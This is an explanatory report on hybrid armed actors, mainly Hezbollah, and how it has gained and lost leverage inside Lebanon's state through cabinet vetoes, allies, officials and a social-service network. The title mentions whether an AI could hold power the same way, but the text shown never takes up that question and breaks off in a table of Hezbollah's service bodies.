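# Hybrid actors inside recognized states: Hezbollah, similar movements, and whether an AI could hold power the same way

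## What is a hybrid actor?

A hybrid actor is an armed movement that holds power both through the institutions of a recognized state, called its host state, and through its own forces and services, which that state does not command. The standard example is Hezbollah, a Shia Islamist movement in Lebanon that Iran has funded and armed since the early 1980s. Hezbollah has members of parliament and cabinet ministers, runs schools and hospitals, and keeps an army separate from the Lebanese one. Groups with some of these features operate in Iraq, Yemen, Libya and Syria. Researchers disagree about how many of these groups the term should cover, and two of the people who did most to spread it now doubt that it is the right term.

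On 1 December 2026 Lebanon's cabinet met at the presidential palace in Baabda, outside Beirut, to decide what to do about half a tonne of explosives from a truck stopped at a checkpoint. Hezbollah had acknowledged that the truck belonged to it and said the explosives were for use against Israeli forces occupying the south. Two of the ministers at the meeting were Hezbollah's. According to Naharnet's *Cabinet refers Dahr al-Baidar case to Judicial Council* (2026), they set out their party's view and walked out, and the cabinet referred the case to the Judicial Council, the country's highest exceptional criminal court. Thousands of Hezbollah's supporters had rallied on the road to the palace. Arab News' *Hezbollah warns of national unrest after Lebanese Cabinet refers explosives case* (2026) reported that a soldier died as protests spread across the capital.

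### The definition and its two scales

The term in this sense comes mainly from The Century Foundation's *Hybrid Actors*, a 2019 study of armed groups in Iraq, Syria and Lebanon by Thanassis Cambanis, Renad Mansour and four others. *Hybrid Actors* treats "nonstate actor" as too broad a category. Some militias look independent but are covert arms of a government. Others are proxies, which an outside state sets up and controls to serve its policy. The study reserves "hybrid" for an armed group that "sometimes operates in concert with the state and sometimes competes with it".

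A hybrid actor wants some of the state's authority and leaves the rest alone. If it survives for long, it tends to take control of parts of the government while building parallel structures outside it. It also keeps the loyalty of a constituency through protection, services, jobs and belief. Nearly every hybrid actor has a patron, an outside state that funds, arms or directs it. Unlike a proxy, a hybrid actor has some latitude to make its own decisions, including ones its patron would not have made.

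Cambanis, Mansour and their colleagues compare groups on two scales. The first, which they call "stateness", is how far a group seeks to take on the functions of a state, such as security, public services or diplomacy. The second is autonomy, or how far the group can act independently of its patron. Neither scale has units, and each group's placement is a judgment based on its history.

Hezbollah ranks high on the first scale and fairly high on the second. It fights wars, conducts its own diplomacy, provides services and sits in government. It depends on Iranian money and weapons, but it has a large Lebanese following and its leaders make many of their own decisions. Three of the study's authors called it "the quintessential hybrid" in Good Authority, a site where political scientists comment on the news.

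Amal, Lebanon's other large Shia party, also began as a militia in similar circumstances, but it has since become a conventional political party. It holds many state positions, including cabinet posts alongside Hezbollah, but its power now rests far more on office and patronage than on a separate army. One analysis therefore treats it as no longer hybrid.

Kataib Hezbollah, an Iraqi group distinct from Lebanon's Hezbollah, was at the other end of the autonomy scale. In 2019 the authors classed it as a classic proxy of Iran.

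On a plain reading, the Islamic State scores high on both scales. At its height it taxed, policed and judged the people of a large territory in Iraq and Syria, and it took orders from no government. Yet the authors find very few hybrid qualities in it, because it set out to destroy the existing states and put a new one in their place. The scales therefore omit the definition's requirement that the group have a working relationship with a host state it intends to preserve. Of the four groups, only Hezbollah has the arms, the offices, the latitude and that relationship.

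*Hybrid Actors* judges a group's success by its longevity, influence and ability to project military and political power. Successful groups tended to have loyal constituents, durable relations with both their host state and their patron state, and a coherent ideology, ideally one that converges with the patron's. These are correlations across seven case studies from three neighboring countries, with an admitted emphasis on groups that Iran supports, so they are weak evidence of what causes success. The failed cases add a little evidence. According to Kısacık's (2023) review of the study, the Awakening, a movement of Sunni tribal fighters in Iraq, ended when its American patron withdrew, and Syria's National Defence Forces never became a hybrid actor because the regime controlled them too tightly.

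Kısacık also objects that the definition was based on Iran's allies and leaves out the larger literature on hybrid warfare. In that literature, which the American analyst Frank Hoffman did much to start in 2007, "hybrid" describes a mix of regular and irregular ways of fighting, and a state can be a hybrid actor too. The two literatures are easy to confuse because Hezbollah is the model case in both. In this report, "hybrid" refers to a movement's position in relation to a state, whatever tactics the movement uses.

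### Force, recognition and control

Describing a movement as partly inside the state and partly outside it requires a definition of the state. Most of this literature takes its definition from the German sociologist Max Weber. In his lecture *Politics as a Vocation* (1919), Weber argued that the purposes of states vary too much to define them, and that their distinctive feature is the use of physical force. He defined a state as a community that successfully claims "the monopoly of the legitimate use of physical force" in its territory.

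Under Weber's definition, other people may use force, as private guards do, but only so far as the state permits it, and the state's claim to a monopoly on force must succeed. A state does not have that monopoly if it cannot enforce its ban on militias, or if it licenses a militia because it is unable to refuse. Hezbollah moved weapons freely through parts of Lebanon for decades, and the government declared its military activities illegal only in March 2026. One could argue that the state had consented before then, but consent it could not have withheld would hardly meet Weber's test.

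Weber also described how modern states came to pass that test. Monarchs took the means of war, administration and finance from the people who owned them, one after another, until everyone who served the state worked with tools that belonged to the state. Weber compared this to how capitalist enterprise separated independent producers from their means of production. A Lebanese army officer does not own his tank, so the army keeps it if the government dismisses him. But Hezbollah's commanders answer to a movement that owns its rockets and pays its fighters, so it would keep its weapons even if the government dismissed its ministers.

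Weber's test concerns control at home. A government can fail it badly and still be recognized by every other government as the government of a state. The usual terms for this come from the American political scientist Stephen Krasner, who distinguishes international legal sovereignty, which is recognition by other states, from domestic sovereignty, which is a government's actual ability to regulate what happens inside its borders. He also describes Westphalian sovereignty, which is freedom from outside authority over the state's internal arrangements.

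Recognition and effective control do not have to go together. Taiwan governs itself effectively although few states recognize it. Many former colonies gained recognition while their new governments controlled rather little, partly because the departing powers needed someone to sign agreements with. Krasner, in *Sovereignty* (1999), calls the general pattern organized hypocrisy, meaning that the norms of sovereignty last for centuries while political leaders constantly violate them to stay in power.

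A hybrid actor holds power inside a state that other countries recognize but whose government lacks full control. Lebanon, for example, has embassies and a seat at the United Nations, and in June 2026 it agreed a framework deal with Israel that involves Hezbollah's disarmament. Only a recognized government could have concluded that deal, but carrying it out depends on Hezbollah, which the government does not command. Hezbollah would have to become a party like Amal if the state gained full control, while taking over the state would make it responsible for the country's debts and electricity cuts and expose it to blame for them. In a 2021 paper for Chatham House, Lina Khatib argued that the position between these two suits Hezbollah best, because it can hold power without responsibility to the Lebanese people.

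Hybrid actors also weaken what Krasner calls Westphalian sovereignty, because the movement brings its foreign patron's influence into the state. Sayigh (2018) adds in *Hybridizing Security* that in Iraq, Lebanon, Libya, Syria and Yemen, several outside powers back rival forces at the same time. In his view, this competition does more damage than outside constraint alone, because it creates a dispute over who may legitimately bear arms that no domestic settlement can resolve.

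### Lebanon's shared offices and its militias

Lebanon reached this condition differently from other states in the region. Sayigh recounts that rulers elsewhere deliberately built parallel forces to protect themselves against coups by their own armies. Lebanese governments instead quietly tolerated the arming of sectarian parties, which gathered pace from the late 1960s, when the Palestine Liberation Organization won an official sanctuary in the country. Ariel Ahram's *Hybrid Security Governance and the Search for the State*, in War on the Rocks, treats Lebanon as the forerunner of what happened in Iraq in the 2000s and in Yemen, Syria and Libya in the 2010s.

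The parties were sectarian because Lebanon's political system was based on confessional power-sharing, which divides public offices among the country's recognized religious communities. By custom since independence in 1943, the president is a Maronite Christian, the prime minister a Sunni Muslim and the speaker of parliament a Shia Muslim. Until the end of the civil war, Christians also had six seats in parliament for every five held by Muslims.

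The Shia did poorly under this arrangement. They had the least powerful of the three posts, and many lived in the neglected south and the Bekaa valley in the east. They had long suffered under both local elites and central authorities (Manara Magazine, 2026) before leaders such as the cleric Musa al-Sadr began to end their marginalization. Amal grew out of his movement in the 1970s.

Civil war broke out in Lebanon in 1975 and lasted fifteen years. The settlement that ended it is named after Taif, the Saudi town where 58 of the 62 deputies present approved it on 22 October 1989. Its text, *The National Accord Document*, gives Christians and Muslims equal numbers of seats in parliament, which each side divides among its own communities. It gives the cabinet as a body executive power and control of the armed forces. The cabinet is to decide by consensus if it can and otherwise by vote, with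 a two-thirds majority for major matters such as war and peace.

The same text describes the abolition of political confessionalism as "a fundamental national objective". The Lebanese constitution, reprinted in DCAF's *Towards Lebanese National Reconciliation* (2009), repeats that aim in its preamble. Article 24 nevertheless requires equal representation of Christians and Muslims until parliament passes a non-confessional election law, and this interim arrangement has lasted for more than thirty-five years. Because each community's share of seats is fixed in advance, an armed party with a strong hold on one community competes mainly against rivals of its own faith and does not need to win over anyone else. The preamble also denies legitimacy to any authority that contradicts the "pact of communal coexistence", which makes it risky for a government to act against the chosen representatives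 of a whole community.

The Taif Agreement required all militias, Lebanese and foreign, to disband and hand their arms to the state within six months, as part of a one-year plan to extend the state's authority over the whole country with its own forces. The six months would begin only after Lebanon had elected a president, formed a new cabinet and reformed its constitution, and it did not reform the constitution until September 1990. According to Peace Accords Matrix's *Paramilitary Groups*, the militias remained active until October of that year, when General Michel Aoun, who had rejected the agreement, was defeated. In 1991 most of the militias gave up their heavy weapons, and several of their leaders became ministers.

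Hezbollah kept its arms. It said it was a resistance movement fighting Israel's occupation of the south, not a militia, and Syria, Iran's ally and the dominant power in postwar Lebanon, allowed the distinction. The agreement gave this argument some support, since a separate chapter calls for "all the necessary measures" to liberate Lebanese land from Israel. But the only forces that chapter mentions are the Lebanese army and United Nations troops, so it is hard to read as permission for a private army. Hezbollah did not disarm after Israel withdrew in 2000. L'Orient Today reports that President Joseph Aoun and Prime Minister Nawaf Salam have both cited the militia clause in calling for Hezbollah's disarmament.

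Hezbollah at first rejected this political system. The movement took shape after Israel invaded Lebanon in 1982, when Iran's Revolutionary Guards trained Shia militants in the Bekaa, some of whom had left Amal. Its founding manifesto, the Open Letter of 1985, pledged obedience to Iran's leader, Ruhollah Khomeini, urged the Lebanese to choose Islamic government, and called the confessional order too unjust to reform. Hezbollah's members later disagreed over whether to run in the 1992 parliamentary elections, the first since the civil war. Khomeini's successor, Ali Khamenei, decided in favor of taking part, and Hezbollah won eight seats.

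For the next thirteen years Hezbollah had deputies but no ministers. Syria protected its weapons, and a seat in cabinet would have added little except a share of the blame for what governments did. In February 2005, a bomb killed the former prime minister Rafik Hariri. Mass protests and foreign pressure forced the Syrian army out by the end of April, and that summer Hezbollah joined a cabinet for the first time. The timing suggests that it joined because, without Syria's protection, it needed a say in decisions that could threaten its weapons.

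### The objection to the word

Within two years of the study's publication, Mansour, who co-wrote it, had turned against its central term. In *The ‘Hybrid Armed Actors’ Paradox* (2021), he argues that calling a group hybrid presupposes a line between the state and everything else, and that analysts draw this line around formal institutions such as ministries, parliament, and the official chain of command. They inherited this line from Weber and from European history. Mansour contends that much of the state power in Iraq was never inside those institutions, so "hybrid" becomes a label for groups that behave like everyone else with power in the country.

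Mansour's evidence is mostly about money and appointments. After Iraq's 2018 elections, the main parties, armed and unarmed, agreed on weak independent ministers and placed their own people in senior civil-service posts, where they could steer contracts and overrule the minister. Army units, federal police and militia brigades share the major road checkpoints and the revenue from them. Iraq's finance minister expected about $8 billion a year from customs and admitted that at most $1 billion reached Baghdad. Mansour questions what one learns by calling an army commander a state actor and a militia commander a hybrid if both live off the same checkpoint.

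*Networks of power* (Mansour, 2021) proposes treating the state as a network and applies this idea to the Popular Mobilization Forces (PMF), an umbrella of mostly Shia armed groups that is legally part of Iraq's armed forces. A party's private economic office may hold more state power than a ministry, and the people who connect these offices include deputies, governors, businessmen and aid workers as well as fighters. If that is right, removing one person changes little. The United States killed the PMF's de facto leader, Abu Mahdi al-Muhandis, in January 2020, and by Mansour's account the strike left armed groups more numerous and did not curb the PMF. That September, the United States threatened to close its Baghdad embassy over militia rocket attacks. Iraq's prime minister, who was unusually friendly to Washington, also wanted the attacks to stop but could not stop them.

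Mansour changed his view of Kataib Hezbollah, which was labeled a proxy in 2019. His 2021 work describes it as a network with politicians, civil servants, businesspeople and charities inside the Iraqi state. He calls it a "vanguard" network, a type he takes from the political scientist Paul Staniland, with a tight leadership and weak ties to any social base. The group didn't meet the 2019 definition because that definition requires a constituency. It was just as entrenched in the bureaucracy despite its weak base, which the proxy label had obscured.

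Cambanis came to agree with much of this. In a later conversation between the two men, published by The Century Foundation, he said the concept had helped show that the state-or-nonstate binary was wrong, but had now reached the limit of its usefulness because powerful actors everywhere combine office, violence and informal deals. He even said the PMF and the New York Police Department had similar relationships to the state, though he acknowledged that the analogy was not exact. This seems to go too far, because a mayor of New York can dismiss the police commissioner and expect the department to obey the next one, while no Lebanese prime minister can do that to the head of Hezbollah.

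The term "hybrid" is still useful for marking that difference. Mansour shows convincingly that informal power does not set hybrid actors apart, and this holds for Lebanon too, where parties without any fighters treat ministries as sources of jobs and contracts. Command of armed force does set them apart. In the same debate, Tim Eaton defended the word "hybrid" for the forces of Khalifa Haftar in eastern Libya. As Mansour reports his view, a state's military has legal status, answers to the formal government and is more than an alliance of loosely affiliated groups. Haftar's forces meet none of these criteria, but Eaton does not think they can count as nonstate either. Hezbollah is more than a loose alliance, but it does not answer to the formal government, and that criterion matters most here. The Taif Agreement gives the cabinet control of the armed forces, and a cabinet that includes Hezbollah's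 ministers can send the Lebanese army anywhere in the country, but it cannot give Hezbollah's own fighters an order and expect them to follow it.

The distinction between state and nonstate also has practical effects, even though it describes Iraq and Lebanon poorly. Gaston (2021), in *Practical Challenges and Hybrid Hypocrisy*, points out that international law and ordinary diplomacy have categories only for states and nonstate groups, so funding, sanctions and legal duties all depend on which a group is. Armed movements know this, and even those that have joined a government, she writes, keep "one foot inside the state and one foot outside", with some of their forces beyond state command and their own sources of income. Foreign governments respond case by case, depending on whose ally the movement is. In January 2021 the US Treasury sanctioned Faleh al-Fayadh, the head of the PMF and a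 serving Iraqi official. Washington had normal relations with the Iraqi foreign ministry, which said it was surprised by the sanctions.

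## How does Hezbollah turn a few government posts into a veto?

Hezbollah usually has two ministers in a Lebanese cabinet of 24 or 30, too few to block anything on their own. It gained a veto by combining with allied ministers to hold more than a third of the cabinet, enough to stop major decisions or bring the government down. Allied deputies also helped it stall parliament, and it has had people inside ministries and security agencies. In May 2008, when a government that included no Hezbollah ministers moved against its military network, Hezbollah seized west Beirut and won its cabinet veto in the settlement that followed. It lost that veto in February 2025, though its ally Amal still holds two posts it can use to obstruct a government.

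### The blocking third

Article 65 of the Lebanese constitution requires two-thirds of the ministers to be present for the cabinet to meet. If the ministers cannot reach consensus, a majority of those present settles ordinary business, but fourteen "basic" matters need the votes of two-thirds of the cabinet as first appointed. These include war and peace, treaties, the budget, the electoral law, senior appointments and the dismissal of a minister. Under Article 69, a government is considered to have resigned once it loses more than a third of the ministers it started with.

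A group of just over a third of the ministers can therefore block decisions on basic matters or bring down the government. The Lebanese call such a group the blocking third. In a cabinet of 30, it takes 11 ministers. If all 11 stay away, 19 remain, one short of a quorum. If they attend and vote no, a basic matter can get at most 19 of the 20 votes it needs. If they resign, the government falls. Ten ministers can't do any of this as long as the other 20 attend and vote together. In a cabinet of 24, the quorum is 16 and the blocking third is 9.

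Ministers who hold a blocking third can also get their way without using any of these powers. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) warned that a blocking third would let Hezbollah and Amal "impose their preferences" on the cabinet, since a prime minister who knows that 11 ministers can end his government will usually consult them first. The list of basic matters makes their position more secure, because nobody can dismiss one of the 11 without a two-thirds vote and the cabinet cannot fill the top posts in the civil service and security agencies over their objection.

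| Cabinet | Ministers | Needed to block | Hezbollah and its allies | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Siniora, from 2005 | 24 | 9 | 6 resigned in November 2006 | Government survived |
| Siniora, from July 2008 | 30 | 11 | 11 | Veto |
| Saad Hariri, from 2009 | 30 | 11 | 10, joined by one of the president's ministers | Government fell in January 2011 |
| Salam, from February 2025 | 24 | 9 | 4, or 5 counting every Shia minister | No veto |

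Hezbollah and its allies first tried resignation in November 2006, when Fouad Siniora's government was about to approve an international tribunal to try Rafik Hariri's killers. All five Shia ministers resigned, and a Christian minister close to the president followed. They were three short of the nine resignations needed to bring down the government, which stayed in office and approved the tribunal without them.

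### The argument from the power-sharing pact

Hezbollah and Amal then argued that a cabinet with no Shia minister, however many ministers it has, violates the pact of coexistence in the constitution's preamble, and that its decisions are therefore void.

The argument has some basis in custom. Lebanese political norms require a legitimate cabinet to represent all the major sects, although no rule fixes how many seats each one gets (Khatib 2021, *How Hezbollah holds sway over the Lebanese state*). Article 95 of the constitution also calls for cabinets to represent the sects fairly.

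Siniora's supporters replied that his cabinet had met that requirement. It had Shia ministers when it took office, they had left by choice, and he had refused to accept their resignations. Articles 65 and 69 count ministers without regard to religion and set how many must leave for a government to fall. If the pact argument were right, five Shia ministers could bring down a government by resigning, even though the constitution requires nine ministers to leave.

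The argument also depends on one political camp controlling all of a community's seats. If even one independent Shia minister stays in the cabinet, the claim that the Shia have been shut out is much harder to defend. This helps explain why Hezbollah and Amal have cared so much about naming every Shia minister, which they were still demanding in 2025, according to the Carnegie Endowment.

The reply is the stronger reading of the constitution, but Nabih Berri could act on the pact argument without a court ruling. Berri, who leads Amal and has been speaker of parliament since 1992, treated Siniora's government as illegitimate and declined to convene parliament to pass its bills. Parliament therefore never ratified the agreement on the tribunal, and in May 2007 the United Nations Security Council brought it into force by resolution. That November the president's term ended without a successor.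 Siniora's government remained in office but could not pass any laws for eighteen months.

### May 2008 and the Doha Agreement

On 6 May 2008 Siniora's cabinet took two decisions that affected Hezbollah's military organization. It removed Wafiq Shuqayr, the head of security at Beirut airport. Government supporters accused him of letting Hezbollah use cameras and listening devices to monitor a runway used by officials. The cabinet also challenged the legality of Hezbollah's private telephone network and planned to ask the courts to rule on it.

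Hezbollah had built this fiber-optic network separately from the state's. According to The Washington Institute's *Showdown Between Hizballah and Beirut*, the government discovered in 2007 that the network reached Beirut, and the telecommunications minister said lines ran close to the seat of government. The state also objected on financial grounds, because telecommunications brought in more than 38 percent of its revenue. Hezbollah considered the network a weapon. Its leader at the time, Hassan Nasrallah, said secure communication between commanders and fighters had been the group's most important strength in the 2006 war with Israel.

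*Lebanon: Hizbollah's Weapons Turn Inward* (International Crisis Group, 2008) gives the fullest early account of what followed. On 7 May a trade union close to the opposition held a general strike, officially over the minimum wage. Few people joined except supporters of Hezbollah and Amal, and the organizers called off a march through mixed Sunni and Shia neighborhoods. Hezbollah and its allies then closed the airport and the main roads. The next day Nasrallah called the cabinet's action "tantamount to a declaration of war" (PBS, 2008). He also called the government illegitimate and told it to revoke its decisions.

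Fighters from Hezbollah and Amal then took west Beirut in less than twelve hours. Their main opponent was the Future Movement, the largest Sunni party, led by Rafik Hariri's son Saad. The army guarded the government's headquarters and the homes of leading politicians but kept out of the fighting, largely because it feared its soldiers would split along religious lines. On 14 May the cabinet revoked both decisions.

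Analysts disagreed at once about whether this was a coup. *Hizbollah Attempts a Coup d'État* (Salem, 2008) called it an attempted coup a day before the cabinet backed down. Crisis Group disagreed, because Hezbollah had left the government in office and handed some of the captured neighborhoods to the army. A well-informed member of the opposition told its researchers that the operation would end once the cabinet withdrew its decisions and returned to negotiations. The settlement supports Crisis Group's reading, since Hezbollah and its allies accepted a minority of cabinet seats just after showing that they could have overthrown the cabinet.

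The operation broke Hezbollah's promise never to use its weapons against other Lebanese, and Nasrallah defended it as a way to protect those weapons. Crisis Group judged that Hezbollah lost almost as much as it gained, because people outside its own constituency increasingly saw it as a Shia militia rather than a national resistance.

The Arab League brought the two sides to Doha, Qatar, where they agreed on 21 May to elect the army commander, Michel Suleiman, as president and form a cabinet of 30. When Siniora announced that cabinet in July, the majority had 16 seats, the opposition 11 and the president 3, according to AsiaNews' *National unity government formed in Beirut* (2008). Eleven seats were exactly what the opposition needed for a veto. The new government's policy statement also recognized a role for "the resistance" in defending the country.

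The thresholds in Articles 65 and 69 are older than Doha, although IRIS, a French research institute, describes the blocking third as a provision that Doha institutionalized. Doha gave the opposition enough seats to use those thresholds. A later prime minister could therefore end the veto by distributing the seats differently, without amending the constitution.

### How the veto brought down a government

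At Doha the parties had promised not to resign from the government or obstruct its work. Saad Hariri became prime minister of the next government after the 2009 election, and by the end of 2010 his cabinet was divided over the tribunal, which seemed likely to indict members of Hezbollah. Hezbollah and its allies demanded an immediate cabinet meeting on the matter. Hariri refused, and their ministers resigned on 12 January 2011, less than three years after Doha.

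The opposition had only ten ministers of its own in Hariri's cabinet, so its veto depended on an eleventh. The Christian Science Monitor's *Hezbollah-led pullout brings down Lebanon's government* identified him as Adnan as-Sayyed, a minister of state whom President Suleiman had nominally chosen as his representative. Khatib writes that Hezbollah's members and supporters held a third of the seats plus one from 2008 until 2019. For Hariri's cabinet, this is true only if as-Sayyed counts as a supporter, which his official position did not show.

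When a government falls, the deputies decide who leads the next one, because the president has to consult them and appoint the candidate most of them prefer. By 25 January a majority had turned against Hariri, and the job went to Najib Mikati, a Sunni businessman whom Hezbollah supported. MERIP's *Lebanon Against Itself Again* (2011) points out that Hariri's camp, not Hezbollah's, held the angry demonstrations that followed. Hezbollah had replaced a hostile prime minister without using force. But it could not stop the tribunal, which sat outside Lebanon and in 2020 convicted a Hezbollah member of the assassination.

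### Allies in cabinet and parliament

Most of the ministers behind the veto belonged to other parties. Hezbollah's most useful ally was the Free Patriotic Movement, a Christian party founded by Michel Aoun, the general whose defeat in 1990 ended the civil war. (He is not related to the current president, Joseph Aoun.) The two parties signed a memorandum of understanding in 2006. This gave Hezbollah a large Christian partner, so its opponents could no longer describe its demands as those of the Shia alone. In return, Hezbollah backed the Free Patriotic Movement in the bargaining over offices, and the movement came to hold more ministries than any other Christian party.

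A former civil servant told Khatib that the alliance also had a commercial side. Members of the Free Patriotic Movement reportedly opened shops across Christian areas and undercut competitors with goods from Hezbollah's smuggling routes. The jobs and low prices supposedly helped the party win seats in 2018. Khatib cites no other source for this, and any such effect would be hard to separate from the party's other advantages, which by then included the presidency.

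In the 2018 election, Hezbollah won 13 of the 128 seats in parliament, the same number as in 2009, while its alliance won 72. Other Lebanese parties form alliances too, but Khatib argues that Hezbollah could set the direction of its alliance, whereas the Future Movement could not do so with its own allies. In January 2020, after mass protests, a cabinet of 20 supposed technocrats took office without Hezbollah's opponents, who had refused to join. Khatib considers that cabinet to have been entirely under Hezbollah's control.

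Allies could also block parliament by staying away. An ordinary session needs a simple majority of deputies, or 65, so 64 absences can stop it. The constitution is unclear about the quorum for electing a president, according to the Library of Congress's *Lebanon Constitutional Law*, but in practice parliament has required two-thirds, or 86, so 43 absences are enough. Hezbollah had 13 deputies and needed 30 more from its allies to block a presidential election.

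It used this method after Suleiman's term ended in May 2014. Hezbollah and its allies boycotted the sessions called to replace him until their opponents agreed to elect Michel Aoun, which happened in October 2016. During the boycott, the difference between the two quorums had an odd result. In November 2014 the deputies met and extended their own term to June 2017, while repeatedly failing to turn up in sufficient numbers to elect a president, as reported in The Christian Science Monitor's *Is sectarian strife in Mideast dimming Lebanon's 'beacon of democracy'?*

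The presidency fell vacant again in October 2022. In June 2023 deputies from Hezbollah, Amal and allied parties voted in the first ballot and then left to prevent a second. This time the delay did not produce the president they wanted. Israel badly weakened Hezbollah in the war of 2023 and 2024, and in January 2025 parliament elected Joseph Aoun, whom Washington was thought to prefer.

Hezbollah and its allies can also cause smaller delays in parliament's committees, which examine bills before the full chamber votes. They have members on every committee and can keep postponing a review. Khatib says that in the committee for women and children, for example, Hezbollah blocked a bill to raise the minimum marriage age because it would have taken power from the religious courts. Every party with committee seats can delay bills this way.

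The speaker has more power than any committee member, because he decides when parliament meets and what it discusses. He must hold one of the 27 Shia seats. Hezbollah, Amal and their allies won all of them in the 2022 election, so parliament had nobody else to choose, and Berri won his seventh term with 65 votes, the minimum needed.

A party that controls the finance ministry can also obstruct the government without any votes. The constitution requires the prime minister and the ministers concerned to sign presidential decrees. Most important decrees involve spending, so a finance minister can hold them up by not signing. Amal and Hezbollah defend their claim to the ministry as a Shia "third signature" beside those of the Maronite president and the Sunni prime minister, although the constitution does not reserve the ministry for any community. Hezbollah may also want the ministry because,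 as Khatib argues, controlling it would help protect the group's money laundering from official scrutiny.

### Officials and informants

According to Khatib, Hezbollah rewards supporters with public jobs more systematically than other parties do, and it coaches Shia candidates for the civil service entrance examination. She also reports an allegation that it has pressed the examining board to lower the pass mark or leak questions, but her only source for this is an unnamed civil servant she interviewed in 2020.

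The most valuable civil service post is director-general, the permanent head of a ministry. Directors-general stay on when ministers change, and they can spend some funds without the minister's signature. A party with a loyal director-general can therefore keep some influence over a ministry after losing the cabinet seat.

Much of the evidence about the security agencies comes from the same set of interviews. Khatib says that she checked what each person told her against other sources, but in several places her notes cite only one unnamed officer or official, and outsiders cannot test what that person said. The following claims are of this kind:

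- A Lebanese army officer said that Hezbollah used its influence in government to obtain particular military appointments in the south, the Bekaa and Beirut's southern suburbs. Khatib also writes that it controlled military intelligence through Shia officers, and the only interview she cites in that passage is with an army officer.
- A security officer described General Security, the agency responsible for passports and border crossings, as a major source of intelligence for Hezbollah. Abbas Ibrahim, whom Khatib considers close to the movement, became its head in 2011 and left in 2023.
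- A security officer said that a Hezbollah section called Unit 900 had agents throughout the state's military, security and civil administrations.
- A security officer said that another section, Unit 927, made monthly payments to officials who helped it. Its liaison officers could tell port or airport staff when a shipment was due, and the staff would keep it out of the records.

Unit 927 is Wafiq Safa's liaison office, and the last claim has some outside support. The US Treasury sanctioned Safa in 2019 and accused him of using ports and border crossings to smuggle goods, including drugs and weapons, and of handling certain shipments so that they avoided scrutiny. The accusation comes from a hostile government, and it covers the smuggling but not the monthly payments.

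If these accounts are broadly right, Hezbollah places supporters in the bureaucracy and takes money from it, as other parties do, but it also has its own security service, which watches the state's agencies and pays people inside them. A party with such contacts does not always need to defeat a decision in cabinet, because it may learn of the decision early or persuade the responsible official not to carry it out.

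The Shuqayr affair is better evidence of how much such officials matter, because it happened in public. Crisis Group inferred from the force of Hezbollah's reaction that Shuqayr had been central to its use of the airport. But the telephone network was also at stake that week, so we cannot know whether Hezbollah would have fought for Shuqayr alone.

### What remains of the veto

Hezbollah and its allies lost their parliamentary majority at the 2022 election, according to The New Arab's *Lebanon postpones parliamentary elections by two years* (2026). They lost their blocking third in February 2025, when Prime Minister Nawaf Salam formed a cabinet of 24 after three weeks of bargaining. L'Orient Today's *Political anatomy of the Salam government* (2025) judged that he had arranged the seats so that the parties could not block decisions. Washington had also pressed hard, and an American envoy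 called Hezbollah's participation in the cabinet a "red line".

The last obstacle was the choice of the fifth Shia minister. Hezbollah and Amal had four, and Salam wanted to choose the other himself. The post went to Fadi Makki, an economist. L'Orient Today's *After two years of caretaker governance and three weeks of negotiations* (2025) counted him in the prime minister's share, while Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper, reported that Amal had approved him. Even with Makki, the two parties would have only five ministers, four short of a blocking third. His position matters more for the argument from the pact, which is weaker if he is willing to stay when the other Shia ministers walk out.

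In earlier cabinets the Free Patriotic Movement could have supplied the missing ministers. It has no ministers in this cabinet, according to Arab News, and its leader, Gebran Bassil, has taken it into opposition. In 2011 Bassil, then energy minister, announced the resignations that ended Hariri's government.

The cabinet meeting of 1 December 2026, about the truckload of explosives, shows that a walkout by Shia ministers cannot now block every cabinet decision. Naharnet reported that four ministers from Hezbollah and Amal attended and that Hezbollah's two then left. Even if all five Shia ministers had gone, the other 19 would still have been a quorum, and referring the case to the Judicial Council is not one of the fourteen matters that need a two-thirds majority. The report mentions no walkout by Amal's ministers, so it would have been difficult to claim that the whole Shia community was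 absent. Hezbollah's health minister, Rakan Nassereddine, complained that the decision was "clearly politicized", an objection to the government's motives rather than its legal power to decide.

Hezbollah can still get what it wants in parliament when enough other parties want it too. On 9 March 2026, a week after the latest war with Israel began, parliament voted 76 to 41, with four abstentions, to postpone the election due in May by two years (Naharnet, *Parliament postpones legislative elections by two years*, 2026). Hezbollah's 13 deputies voted in favor and the Free Patriotic Movement voted against. If Hezbollah's deputies had switched sides, the measure would still have passed by 63 to 54. The main Christian parties wanted a shorter delay and called the two-year postponement illegal (L'Orient Today, 2026). The Constitutional Council unanimously rejected the challenges on 7 April (International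 IDEA, *Lebanon*, 2026).

The postponement had mixed effects for Hezbollah. A speaker serves for the life of the parliament that elected him, so Berri can now stay until May 2028. But a government must resign when a new parliament takes office, so the postponement also prolonged a cabinet in which Hezbollah has no veto. Another delay is possible. In October 2026 Tayyar, the Free Patriotic Movement's website, carried a newspaper report in which unnamed political sources predicted that a subcommittee's work on the electoral law could become the pretext for one. The sources did not single out Hezbollah, and the party opposed the last extension.

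Hezbollah could in principle still boycott a presidential election, but Joseph Aoun's term runs until January 2031, and without the Free Patriotic Movement it would find it harder to get 43 deputies to stay away. It is much less clear how much of Hezbollah's network of officials remains, because Khatib's interviews took place before the war of 2023 and 2024. The seizure of the truck in November 2026 shows at least that Hezbollah's contacts can no longer guarantee that a shipment will get through.

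The two strongest formal levers left are the speaker's office, held by Berri, and the finance ministry, headed by his close associate Yassin Jaber. Hezbollah now has to persuade Amal to use them on its behalf, and Amal has its own position in the state to protect.

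## How do services and money tie people to Hezbollah?

Hezbollah runs clinics, schools, a construction association, a foundation for the families of dead fighters, and a lender that by one count had more than 300,000 clients in 2024. Almost all of these are in Shia areas, and some give priority to fighters and their families. The Lebanese state pays for part of the network, though Iran is probably the largest funder. Research on Lebanon's parties suggests that they use services more to reward active supporters than to win new ones. Since 2024, Israeli bombing, foreign sanctions and Lebanese restrictions have weakened the network, and many people who rely on it have lost their homes.

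### The service network

Hezbollah and Amal could claim to speak for all Shia in cabinet and parliament because they held nearly every Shia seat. Services may be one reason they held those seats. Hezbollah opened its first medical centers around Baalbek and Nabatieh in the mid-1980s, then moved into Beirut's southern suburbs, and set up most of its institutions after the civil war ended in 1990. Melani Cammett and Sukriti Issar counted these institutions in *Bricks and Mortar Clientelism* (2010), using ministry records, brochures and interviews. Their figures predate the recent wars, so they show the network's design better than its present size.

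| Body | Work | Size or legal position |
|---|---|---|
| Jihad al-Binaa | Construction, water, farming | Exempt from tax and customs since 2000 |
| Martyrs Foundation | Support for families of dead fighters, medical care | Exempt from tax and customs since 1995 |
| Islamic Health Organization | Clinics | 24 clinics in 2010 |
| Al-Mahdi network and associated agencies | Schools | 26 schools in 2010 |
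| Al-Emdad | Aid to very poor families | No reliable count |
| Al-Qard al-Hassan | Interest-free loans | Over 300,000 clients in 2024, by one count |

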